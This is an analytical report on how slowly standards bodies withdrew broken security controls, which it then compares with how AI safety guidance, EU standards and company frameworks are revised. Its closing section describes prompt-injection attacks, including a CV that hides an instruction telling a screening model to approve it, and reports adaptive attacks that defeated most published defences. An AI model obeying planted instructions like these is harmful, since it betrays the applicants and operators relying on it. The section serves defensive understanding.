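Standards bodies have taken from eight months to almost 19 years to act against a broken control, and the longest delay has not ended. Formal procedures explain little of the difference. Withdrawal was quickest when few people still depended on the control and nobody had an easy way to patch it, and slowest when many people depended on it or nobody pressed for a decision.

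### Fourteen cases on one clock

Fourteen controls had both a published break and a standards body that had to respond to it. The count excludes SIKE and HAWK because NIST never standardised them, and today's elliptic curves because nobody has published an attack on them. The response time for Triple DES starts in August 2016, when researchers disclosed Sweet32, two months before they presented it at a conference.

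| Control | First published break | Practical break | Deprecated or banned | Revision lag | Last permitted use | Break to last permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL 3.0 | October 2014 | Same | June 2015, RFC 7568 | 8 months | June 2015 | 8 months |
| DES | July 1998 | Same | November 1999, revised NIST standard | 1 year 4 months | May 2007 | 8 years 10 months |
| RC4 in TLS | March 2013 | July 2015 | February 2015, RFC 7465 | 1 year 11 months | February 2015 | 1 year 11 months |
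| Credit-file questions | May 2015 | Same | June 2017, NIST login guidance | 2 years 1 month | June 2018 | 3 years 1 month |
| Triple DES | August 2016 | Same | March 2019, NIST transition schedule | 2 years 7 months | December 2023 | 7 years 4 months |
| TKIP | November 2008 | Same | 2012, IEEE 802.11 | Just over 3 years | n/a | n/a |
| WEP | October 2000 | August 2001 | June 2004, IEEE 802.11i | 3 years 8 months | June 2010, card data only | 9 years 8 months |
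| SHA-1 signatures | February 2005 | February 2017 | January 2011, NIST transition schedule | 5 years 11 months | December 2013 | 8 years 10 months |
| MD5 | August 2004 | December 2008 | March 2011, RFC 6151 | 6 years 7 months | n/a | n/a |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | August 2007 | n/a | June 2015, revised NIST publication | 7 years 10 months | June 2015 | 7 years 10 months |
| Recovery questions | July 2008 | Later in 2008 | June 2017, NIST login guidance | 8 years 11 months | June 2018 | 9 years 11 months |
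| TLS 1.0 | September 2011 | Same | March 2021, RFC 8996 | 9 years 6 months | March 2021 | 9 years 6 months |
| MD4 | 1996 | n/a | March 2011, RFC 6150 | About 15 years | n/a | n/a |
| Text-message codes | January 2008 | Same | Never | 18 years 11 months so far | No date set | Still open |

The median revision lag is about four years and nine months, halfway between the lags for WEP and SHA-1. For the ten controls with a last permitted date, the median time from the break to that date is eight years and four months.

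These figures come from fourteen famous cases, not a representative sample. People remember a withdrawal because the attack made news or the delay became embarrassing, so algorithms that a committee dropped quietly are easy to miss. The cases also overlap, since MD4, MD5 and SHA-1 share a basic design, and WEP and TKIP both use the RC4 cipher.

The median also depends on judgement calls. Excluding text-message codes, which NIST has never deprecated, lowers it to three years and eight months. Measuring the Triple DES delay from Phillip Rogaway's warning in 2011 instead of the Sweet32 attack would raise it to six years and three months.

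The standards body explains little of the variation in speed. The IETF's five lags range from eight months to about 15 years, and NIST's seven range from 16 months to almost 19 years.

### Most of the delay came before the first draft

In four cases, the time a standards body took to start a revision can be separated from the time it spent on the text. NIST drafted its restriction on DES six months after the key-search machine and needed another ten months to finish. With Triple DES, it waited 23 months and then finished in eight months.

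In the two long cases, most of the delay came before revision began. The first IETF draft to deprecate TLS 1.0 appeared six years and nine months after the BEAST attack, and publication took another two years and nine months. Recovery questions also waited six years and nine months, from July 2008 until NIST called for comments in April 2015, and the revision then took two years and two months. Starting sooner could have saved more than six years in either case, compared with a year or two from a faster procedure.

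### SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0

The closest comparison in the table is between POODLE, the fastest case, and BEAST, one of the slowest. Both attacks recovered login cookies from connections in CBC mode, and the same committee and browser makers dealt with both. Yet the protocol broken by POODLE lasted another eight months, and the one broken by BEAST another nine and a half years.

TLS 1.0 was far more widely used than SSL 3.0 when each was broken. *Coming of Age* (Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues, 2018) covers 319 billion encrypted connections from universities and research networks, mostly in North America. TLS 1.0 carried nearly all of that traffic in January 2012, four months after BEAST, and still carried 2.8% in February 2018. SSL 3.0 already carried almost none by mid-2014, before POODLE.

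SSL 3.0 was also harder to repair than TLS 1.0. Barnes, Thomson and colleagues (2015), in *Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0*, explained that the fix for CBC mode relied on extensions, which arrived only with TLS 1.0. The only practical alternative to CBC in SSL 3.0 was RC4, which was also failing. TLS 1.0 remained usable because browser makers could block BEAST with a small change to how they sent data.

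Because the two protocols differ in both respects, comparing them does not settle which mattered more. RC4 helps separate the two factors. Kotzias and colleagues found it in about 60% of connections in August 2013, and it had no good workaround. The IETF banned it in 23 months. Wide use slowed the IETF much less when it could not patch the problem.

The SSL 3.0 ban was also unusual in that three of its four authors worked for companies that had already decided to drop the protocol, two at Mozilla and one at Google. However, more than 45% of web servers still accepted SSL 3.0 in September 2015, three months after the ban, and just under 25% did in May 2018. This did little harm, because up-to-date browsers no longer used it.

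### Security questions and text-message codes

In a single set of guidelines published in June 2017, NIST withdrew recovery questions and kept text-message codes as a restricted method. The evidence against each was then about nine years old.

The codes gave much better protection against phishing. Removing them would also have left many people with only a password, whereas a website without recovery questions could reset passwords in other ways. NIST gave a similar reason in 2025, when it called the codes necessary for some public services.

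The wireless industry's trade association also defended text-message codes by lobbying NIST to keep its guidance neutral between technologies, while no comparable group defended security questions. It is hard to tell how much the lobbying mattered, because the practical argument for the codes was strong enough to explain the outcome by itself.

### Other proposed causes

Having a replacement ready did not guarantee fast revision. Nine of the fourteen controls had a published replacement when researchers broke them: SSL 3.0, DES, Triple DES, TKIP, SHA-1, MD5, Dual_EC_DRBG, TLS 1.0 and MD4. Their lags ran from eight months to about 15 years, nearly the whole range for the fourteen. Dual_EC_DRBG is the clearest case of slow revision despite a replacement, because the NIST publication that specified it also offered three better generators.

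A published replacement helps only once most systems can use it. *An Assessment Framework for Application-Level Cryptographic Agility* (2026) puts the move from SHA-1 to SHA-256 at about ten years, even though programs call both functions the same way and only the output length differs. Every program that used SHA-1 had to be found, changed, tested and reinstalled. *On PQC Migration and Crypto-Agility* (2021) gives "more than five years" for the same move and lists slow product updates as a cause. The two figures probably start from different dates.

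*Hardware that nobody could update.* Old equipment lengthened users' notice period more than it delayed the decision. The IEEE deprecated WEP in less than the median time, although most Wi-Fi chips could not run the long-term replacement. Shops then had another six years to remove it from tills and scanners. Triple DES users had four years and nine months between deprecation and the last permitted day. Barker and colleagues note that many devices have a fixed RSA key size, so their owners must replace the whole device to get a longer key. The guidance on recovery questions took almost nine years to change, although no special hardware was involved.

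Some equipment is never updated, however much notice its makers get. *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (2026) examined apps for internet-connected devices that their makers had abandoned, and found weak or obsolete encryption in about 8% of them. The most common of these methods was DES, 19 years after US agencies had to stop using it.

*The break affected only some uses.* NIST can respond to a partial break with a partial measure, sometimes quickly. It cut the data limit for Triple DES the year after the Sweet32 attack. It warned agencies about SHA-1 signatures within 13 months of the break and left the other uses alone. But the control then stays in the standard, and its remaining uses can take decades to remove. Limited attacks have not always led to slow decisions. The IETF banned RC4 within two years of the first attack on it in web traffic, although that attack was not quite practical.

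*Visible theft.* NIST banned credit-file questions two years after criminals used them to get into taxpayers' accounts, and the card industry set an end date for WEP 20 months after TJX disclosed its losses. But NIST approved recovery questions in 2011 despite the 2008 intrusion into Sarah Palin's email, and it dropped its plan to deprecate text-message codes seven weeks after the first confirmed thefts by interception. SHA-1, by contrast, lost its approval for signatures six years before anyone produced a collision. Theft seems to have had most effect on organisations that suffered the losses or bad publicity themselves, such as the tax authority and Singapore's banks.

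*Scheduled reviews.* NIST had promised in 1993 to consider alternatives to DES in 1998, which may have helped it respond quickly to the key-search machine that year. Otherwise, revising a document rarely led NIST to remove a broken control. It published six new editions that still contained a control researchers had already publicly broken: three of the hash standard, two of the login guidance and one of the publication on random number generators.

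A fixed date can also become a constraint. In a November 2024 discussion, Bernstein asked NIST to end the use of elliptic curves sooner, and Mike Ounsworth pointed out that the draft timetable included no way to bring its dates forward if quantum computing advanced faster than expected. Two years later NIST had to promise a new timetable.

*Consensus rules.* The IETF, which works by consensus, produced the fastest withdrawal in the table, even though a consensus process gives people who rely on an old control a chance to block its removal. NIST, where no outsider has a veto, produced the slowest. Users of the old control can also lose the argument, as in 2015, when the supporters of another year of SHA-1 certificates withdrew their proposal after researchers published a lower estimate of the cost of an attack.

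Enforcers able to set a date had their greatest effect on when people stopped using a broken control. Certification authorities issued SHA-1 certificates for years after NIST's warning, and largely stopped once Microsoft and Google set dates. But Microsoft did not announce its date until eight years and nine months after the first break. The card industry moved its deadline for SSL and early TLS back by two years, and Mozilla briefly restored TLS 1.0 during the pandemic. Browser makers in particular preferred to act when the disruption would be small. By the time they announced the end of SSL 3.0 and of the old TLS versions, each accounted for well under 1% of connections.

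Even very low use does not guarantee that an algorithm will be removed. Kotzias and colleagues found that only 0.3% of connections used Triple DES in 2018, but the user's software still offered it in more than 69%. Browser makers kept it as a last resort for outdated servers.

### Research on slow committees

Part of this delay is the time a committee takes to agree on a text. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) covers 3,521 drafts that IETF working groups considered between 1993 and 2003. Drafts that became standards took 774 days on average. Over roughly the same period, the internet became commercial, and the share of IETF participants who worked for companies rose from about half to more than 80%.

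Simcoe models a committee in which each member sponsors a rival proposal and everyone must agree before it can adopt one. Some waiting is worthwhile because the proposals improve over time, but members wait too long when the winner would profit privately and cannot cheaply compensate the losers.

Commercial working groups might also be slow for other reasons, such as harder technical problems. Simcoe therefore used a comparison group: documents that went through the same process but carried no official endorsement, so that companies had little reason to fight over them. The calculation was

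T = αS + βD + τ(S × D) + other factors

T is the number of days to agreement. S is 1 for a standard and 0 for a document in the comparison group, and D is the percentage of addresses on the group's mailing list that belonged to companies. β measures the delay that commercial groups had with every document, and τ measures the extra delay for standards alone. Simcoe estimated τ at 7.8 days. A rise of 30 percentage points in company participation would therefore add

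30 × 7.8 = 234 days

or about eight months. Other versions of the calculation gave between 4 and 12 days per point.

The IETF has slowed further since then. In *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021) found that the average time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. In *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, Huitema (2021) took 20 random RFCs from each of three years and found medians of 365 days in 1998, 1,081 in 2008 and 1,221 in 2018.

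In *Speed of the standards process* (2023), Perkins, who worked on the first of these studies, attributed the slowdown to complexity and the need to stay compatible with older documents. Drafts had not become clearly longer, but they went through more than twice as many revisions, and over 30% of the documents published in 2020 updated or replaced an earlier one. This explanation is compatible with Simcoe's, which covers an earlier period.

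These studies mostly concern new standards. Huitema's sample includes one withdrawal, the 2018 RFC that deprecated Triple DES and RC4 in Kerberos, a system for logging in to company networks. That RFC took 548 days, less than half the median for that year. The working group needed only 76 days, although an earlier draft had stagnated in a different group. The document then spent 280 days with the IESG, mostly because the committee had to decide whether to label an older RFC obsolete or historic and nobody was pushing for an answer. The final check took another 99 days, largely because one author was busy as an IESG member.

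The SSL 3.0 ban raised a similar question about its formal category. According to the IETF's history of *Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* (2015), the draft went back to the IESG on 22 May 2015, changed category on 25 May and returned to the authors the next day. Both questions were clerical, but this one took four days and the other took 280, probably because people were waiting for the SSL 3.0 ban.

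Farrell and Simcoe, in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, treat a deadlocked committee as a war of attrition, in which each side hopes the other will tire first. They find that a neutral person with the power to break deadlocks can improve the result, even without knowing which proposal is better. That remedy suits a dispute like the one over how strongly to warn people against using WEP. It would not have helped with Dual_EC_DRBG or MD4, where revision stalled because nobody had made the standards bodies address the question.

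### The case for going slowly

Revising guidance too quickly can push users towards something just as weak, which was the risk in the advice to switch to RC4 after the BEAST attack. That advice probably did little damage, since Kotzias and colleagues saw no significant rise in RC4 traffic afterwards.

Quick repairs have also failed. Lucky Thirteen, a 2013 attack on CBC mode, worked by timing a server's responses. Amazon's fix did not work, and OpenSSL's introduced a new, similar fault, according to the 35C3 conference slides *The Rocky Road to TLS 1.3 and better Internet encryption*. TKIP worked as a stopgap for WEP, but its users had to migrate twice.

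John Mattsson of the telecoms company Ericsson made a related objection in the 2024 discussion of NIST's post-quantum timetable. Moving a whole industry to a new algorithm can take 20 years, so a 2035 deadline forces companies to put the first available software into their products, and Mattsson expected much of it to have serious bugs. He recommended using the new methods together with the old ones to manage that risk. He also thought NIST should have picked the most promising algorithms much earlier, since the late choice was partly responsible for the hurry.

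Waiting can sometimes avoid an extra migration. NIST had projected since 2005 that agencies would need stronger keys by 2031. According to Barker and colleagues, NIST later arranged its dates so agencies could go directly from their current keys to post-quantum methods.

Withdrawing a control can also lock people out. Health insurance applicants without mobile phones had a real problem when NIST banned credit-file questions, and many older people and travellers still depend on text messages. The standards body does not buy the new tills, staff the help desks or turn people away from a benefits website, so it has good reason to listen to those who do. Theft victims also bear costs, but they seldom comment on drafts.

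These arguments support a long delay before a control is banned, but they are much weaker reasons to leave the official recommendation unchanged. A warning doesn't require anyone to buy anything, and new systems can avoid a deprecated control while old ones keep running. NIST handled SHA-1 signatures reasonably well, warning agencies after 13 months and giving them nearly eight more years to comply. By contrast, it added recovery questions to its guidance after the evidence against them had appeared.

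### The harm while controls stayed approved

The length of a delay does not reliably predict the damage. Browsers accepted SHA-1 certificates for almost 12 years after the first break, and no forged one is publicly known. Credit-file questions lasted only two years after the thefts from the tax authority became public, but those thefts had already affected more than 700,000 people. The intruders who stole at least 45.7 million card numbers from TJX probably got in through WEP, which the card industry's rules still permitted when the company disclosed the theft.

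The difficulty and expense of the attack explain much of this. Forging a SHA-1 certificate would still have been expensive in 2020, whereas by 2007 an attacker could break WEP in minutes, and an impostor needed only stolen personal data to pass credit-file questions. Standards bodies that can't revise everything quickly should therefore prioritize controls that attackers can defeat many times with little money or effort. By that test, NIST was right to worry in 2016 about "en masse" attacks on text-message codes.

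## How AI safety guidance is written and updated

NIST, ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC, the European Commission and AI companies write most of the guidance on AI safety, and almost all of it is voluntary. NIST has not published a new edition of its AI Risk Management Framework since January 2023. CEN-CENELEC took three years and five months to deliver the first standard the Commission requested for the EU's AI Act. The companies have rewritten their own safety rules every 7 to 16 months, but they can weaken those rules without anyone's consent.

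| Document | First published | Legal force | Rule for revision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, AI Risk Management Framework | 26 January 2023 | Voluntary | Regular review, with a formal one by 2028 | Version 1.0, revision in progress |
| NIST, Generative AI Profile | 26 July 2024 | Voluntary | NIST updates it alongside the framework | Tied to the framework's revision |
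| NIST, taxonomy of attacks (AI 100-2) | January 2024 | Voluntary | New dated editions | Second edition, with a draft of the third open for comment |
| NIST, control overlays for AI | Concept paper, 14 August 2025 | Voluntary so far | Drafts and comments | In development |
| NIST, Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, 16 December 2025 | Voluntary | Drafts and comments | In development |
| ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation | December 2023 | Voluntary, with optional certification | Review at least every five years | First edition |
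| European standards for the AI Act | October 2026 | Voluntary, but following one counts as evidence of compliance | Public enquiry and votes by national bodies | One published, the rest in development |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | 10 July 2025 | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | The EU's AI Office encourages revision "as appropriate" | In use |
| Company safety frameworks | From September 2023 | The company's own promise, which some laws require it to publish | At least yearly review under California law and the EU code | Several versions each |

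### NIST's documents

Congress ordered the AI Risk Management Framework in a 2020 law. NIST held three workshops and published two drafts before finishing it. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides risk management into four functions: *govern* (assign responsibilities), *map* (identify risks), *measure* (assess them) and *manage* (respond to them). The Generative AI Profile applies these functions to systems that produce text or images and suggests just over 200 actions.

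NIST calls its AI Risk Management Framework a "living document", but the clearest instruction to revise it came from the White House, which told NIST on 23 July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The instruction followed a change of government policy, not evidence that a safety measure had failed. Sixteen months later, a revision is in progress.

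It is hard to say what would count as a published break of NIST's framework. WEP's designers promised to keep traffic private, so an attack could prove them wrong. NIST asks organisations to measure risk but prescribes no particular test, so showing that some test fails does not contradict the framework. NIST therefore has no approval to withdraw when a test fails, and there is no revision lag to calculate.

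The taxonomy of attacks is closer to NIST's encryption guidance, because it lists specific attacks and the defences against them. NIST published the second edition on 24 March 2025, according to its *News & Updates*. The draft of the third, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), appeared on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. Hamin's four co-authors work for NIST, Northeastern University, the UK AI Security Institute and ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices. NIST (2026) says the draft concentrates on attacks on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and should give later standards a common vocabulary. The taxonomy doesn't require anyone to stop using a defence that a listed attack defeats.

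The draft has a new number, SP 2400-102, and calls its subject "super intelligence", or SI, the term NIST now uses instead of AI. The risk framework appears under that heading on NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017), which the agency updated in September 2026.

NIST's work on securing AI systems is at an earlier stage. Its control overlays adapt SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must use, so the overlays could eventually bind those agencies. The Cyber AI Profile adds priorities for AI to NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework. NIST scheduled a workshop for January 2026 to discuss both. *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warned that the profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and for plaintiffs who sue over poor security. An outdated profile could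 then protect a company that relied on an obsolete safeguard.

Guidance on AI incidents has moved more quickly. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) reported that in October NIST and CISA, working with the NSA, issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) proposed updating SP 800-61, the agency's general guide to handling security incidents, which was last revised in April 2025.

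### The delayed European standards

The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices, and leaves the technical detail to standards. Regulators presume that a company following a standard cited in the Official Journal meets the corresponding part of the law.

The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, had existed since June 2021.

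In autumn 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, including permission to publish a standard without the usual final vote, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation, which takes part in their AI standards committee. Around the same time, CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reported that the European Commission was pressing for the "long-overdue" standards and that the quality management standard had reached public enquiry.

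That standard, EN 18286:2026, was the first to take effect under the Act. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that its reference was in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard came 18 months after the original deadline, and the others were still in development.

The missing standards also delayed the law's high-risk rules. ETUC reported in December 2025 that the Commission had proposed to make their start depend on whether standards were available. The final amendment set new fixed dates instead. Rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, moved by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, moved by a year, to 2 August 2028.

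Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the amendment more cosmetic than real and argued that Brussels had only gained time. The postponement does not produce a standard, but without it companies would have had to meet the requirements in August 2026 with no standard to follow, much like the organisations that face a deadline for post-quantum encryption before they can buy a certified product.

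Adopting an existing international standard would have been quicker, and the European Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's quality-management requirement. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had rejected the standard because of "foundational differences" over the meaning of risk and the purpose of a management system. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm.

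### The code for general-purpose models

The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and instead points developers to the code of practice. Following the code can help a company show that it meets the law, but it does not carry the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

A clause in the AI Act requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to encourage and help with revisions to such codes "as appropriate", particularly as standards emerge. The clause sets no interval for revisions.

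The Commission can also explain the code without changing it. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets the commitment on who within a company is responsible for the most serious risks. Signatories must assign four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and describe them in their safety frameworks, and the report adds a checklist for doing so. Guidance like this can quickly clarify an unclear passage, but it would not remove a measure that had stopped working.

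### Who takes part and who can object

No outsider can veto a NIST draft, although the White House ordered NIST to revise its risk framework. The European committee is larger and harder to observe. Its November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen had about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries.

National standards bodies appoint the committee's experts and cast the votes. Groups representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment may join the working groups and submit opinions on drafts. CEN-CENELEC (2026) lists them as observers in the full committee who may comment at both the public enquiry and the final vote. Skipping the final vote removes one of their two chances to comment. They do have some influence, since the small-business group chairs the working group for the risk and quality management standards.

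The balance of interests on the committee is disputed. Euronews (2025) reported a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that put civil society at 9% of the committee. The Commission cited a survey begun in March 2025 that put civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together at more than half. Both figures could be right, because the second covers three additional groups. Outsiders cannot check either figure, because the membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert.

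Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who asked the Commission in November 2026 to ensure more openness in the development of EU AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman had noted in an earlier letter that the public could not see the committee's agendas or minutes. The Commission had argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

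Secrecy makes it harder to tell why a standards body is slow to revise its guidance. The IEEE's papers on WEP are public, so anyone can read the 2001 argument over how strongly to warn users. If an expert on the European committee warned that a proposed test did not work, outsiders might never find out.

Seven European Commission officials are registered with the committee as observers, who advise on the law but do not draft or vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. Once a standard is in force, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to it, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference to the standard.

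### Guidance without a settled measurement

Cryptographers could calculate a safe data limit for Triple DES, but no comparable formula exists for the safety of an AI model.

The Commission's checklist for European standards requires reproducible tests that show objectively whether a product meets the law. Such tests are hard to design when experts disagree about what to test. A quality-management standard avoids much of this difficulty because it covers how a company organises its work and does not need a score for the model, which probably helps explain why it was finished first. ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU code's rules on responsibility have the same advantage. However, a company can follow every procedure in such documents and still rely on a test that misses the danger.

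The measurement of *uplift* is a good example. Uplift is how much better people do a task, such as planning a cyberattack, with an AI system than without it. A typical study compares two groups:

U = p₁ − p₀

Here p₁ is the share of people who succeed with the AI system and p₀ the share who succeed without it. With n people in each group, the standard error of the result is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

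If 30% of one group of 50 people succeed and 20% of another group of 50 do, the uplift is 10 percentage points. The standard error is 8.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +27, and researchers could not tell from the study whether the model was harmless or dangerous. Detecting a true difference of 10 points 80% of the time would take about 290 people per group. Researchers also have to decide how skilled the participants should be, how much time they get and which other tools they may use, and each choice can change the result. NIST opened a draft on such methods, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment on 24 November.

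NIST is also trying to make test scores more trustworthy. A model may have seen the questions in a public test during training, which makes its score misleading. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST service that grades models in selected areas on data that only NIST holds.

The agency has also argued against relying on any single approval. In June, NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends the logician Kurt Gödel's reasoning to AI. Gödel showed that any consistent system of mathematics rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. NIST presented the proof as support for monitoring AI systems continuously and updating their defences. It still issues its own guidance in editions, with rounds of comment between them.

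### Revision compared with model releases

The UK AI Security Institute had tested Claude Mythos Preview by April 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Major releases were therefore months apart.

| Document or model | Start | End | Interval | Document that fixes the end |
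|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST risk framework | Version 1.0, January 2023 | Still open, December 2026 | 3 years 10 months so far | NIST, framework web page |
| European standards | Request, May 2023 | First standard, October 2026 | 3 years 5 months | European Parliament Research |
| NIST taxonomy | Second edition, March 2025 | Draft of third, November 2026 | 1 year 8 months | Hamin |
| OpenAI's framework | First version, December 2023 | Second, April 2025 | 1 year 4 months | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework |
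| Anthropic's policy | Second version, October 2024 | Third, February 2026 | 1 year 4 months | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy |
| NIST taxonomy | First edition, January 2024 | Second, March 2025 | 1 year 2 months | NIST, *News & Updates* |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Second version, February 2025 | Third, September 2025 | 7 months | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework |
| Claude Mythos | Preview, April 2026 | Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | 7 months | Anthropic, release announcement |

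NIST released its second taxonomy slightly faster than OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their rules, so a government agency can keep pace with the companies on a nonbinding document that doesn't require a vote.

### Company frameworks

A company safety framework is a set of rules that a developer writes for itself, like a standard with a single user. It lists the dangerous abilities to test for, such as help with making biological weapons, and the safeguards the company must have before it trains or releases a model with those abilities.

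The main argument for company-written rules is that the people who find a fault can also change the rule. A company doesn't need a public comment period, and it can make small changes between major versions, as Anthropic did twice in the spring of 2025. It also has access to unreleased models, whereas a standards committee usually must wait for published research. And a company can enforce its rules by holding back a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

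One objection to companies writing their own safety rules is that they can loosen them as easily as tighten them, often when following them has become expensive. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to reduce its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. In the third version, Anthropic no longer promised to do so regardless of its competitors, and it added regular public risk reports. It argued that a pause by one developer would achieve little if the others carried on.

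That argument may be correct, but the company making it stood to gain from the change. Standards bodies loosen their rules too, as NIST did when it dropped its plan to deprecate text-message codes. Unlike the company, NIST published the drafts and had to answer objections before it decided.

Regulators have begun to require AI developers to explain changes to their safety frameworks. A California law that took effect in January 2026 makes large developers publish a framework, review it every year and give reasons for any significant change within 30 days. Signatories of the EU code must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have grounds to think them inadequate, and must log how and why they changed them. These rules make it visible when a company weakens its framework, but the company can still do so without anyone's approval.

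### Timetables in the US bills

Congress has not passed any of the main bills on advanced AI. A June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have required audits of the leading developers every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). These developers release major models about that often, but an audit only helps if the auditors' tests are current.

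Transformer, a news site on AI policy, compared three later proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, so the timing of the check would depend on the release, not a fixed schedule. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

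If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. If Anthropic released a new generation of Claude Mythos every seven months, it would release two more in that time. The delay would give a new regulator time to hire staff and write tests, but tests written at the start could be out of date by the end.

The companies are also trying to shape the legislation. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that passing it could prevent stronger rules later.

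## AI safety measures that have been shown to fail

Researchers and developers have published evidence against three kinds of AI safety measure: defences against hidden instructions, legal thresholds based on computing power, and fixed tests of what a model can do. Official and industry bodies warned about hidden instructions within a year. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a harder test ready about seven months after a model first beat its old one. Neither of the two main legal thresholds appears to have changed. As with NIST's risk framework, there is usually no formal approval to withdraw, so response times here are measured to the first warning or change of advice.

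### Instructions hidden in text

An application built on a language model usually puts the developer's instructions and outside text, such as an email or a web page, into a single prompt. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone plants instructions in the outside text and the model follows them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published on 8 December 2025. Recruiters use a model to score job applications, an applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so.

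SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can stop it with parameterised queries, which make the database treat whatever a visitor types as data rather than as commands. A language model has no such boundary between data and commands, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything that came before.

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in a blog post on 12 September 2022, a day after another programmer had demonstrated it on Twitter. The post is a reasonable starting point for timing the response, although it described a weakness in the models before most of the defences existed. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes advice on software security, put prompt injection first in its list of risks for language-model applications in August 2023. The NCSC warned about it the same month, as ThreatDown's *Prompt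 injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC* reported. NIST covered it in the first edition of its taxonomy of attacks in January 2024. These warnings came 11 to 16 months after Willison's post, about as long as NIST took to issue its 2006 warning on SHA-1 signatures.

Developers responded with filters that look for suspicious text, training that teaches a model to give the developer's instructions priority, and markers that label outside text as data. Many of these defences did well in their designers' own tests but failed when other researchers ran *adaptive* tests, in which the attacker studies a defence and adjusts to it. In early 2025 one group got past all eight defences it tested, with attacks that succeeded more than half the time. That October a group including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 defences, most of which had let through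 almost no attacks in their designers' reported results. The group's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

By 2025 the NCSC had become more pessimistic about prompt injection. In 2023 it had suggested that prompt injection might be the SQL injection of the future, according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). The NCSC's David C now wrote that developers may never fully prevent it and should plan for some attacks to succeed, and that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate a successful attack. David C was also wary of filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways, and of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" the attacks.

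David C still recommends some of the weaker defences because they make attacks harder, but mainly advises limiting the damage with ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement. For instance, a model that reads email from strangers should have no more power than a stranger would. David C also advises developers to log what the model does and investigate failed attacks, because an attacker will usually need several attempts.

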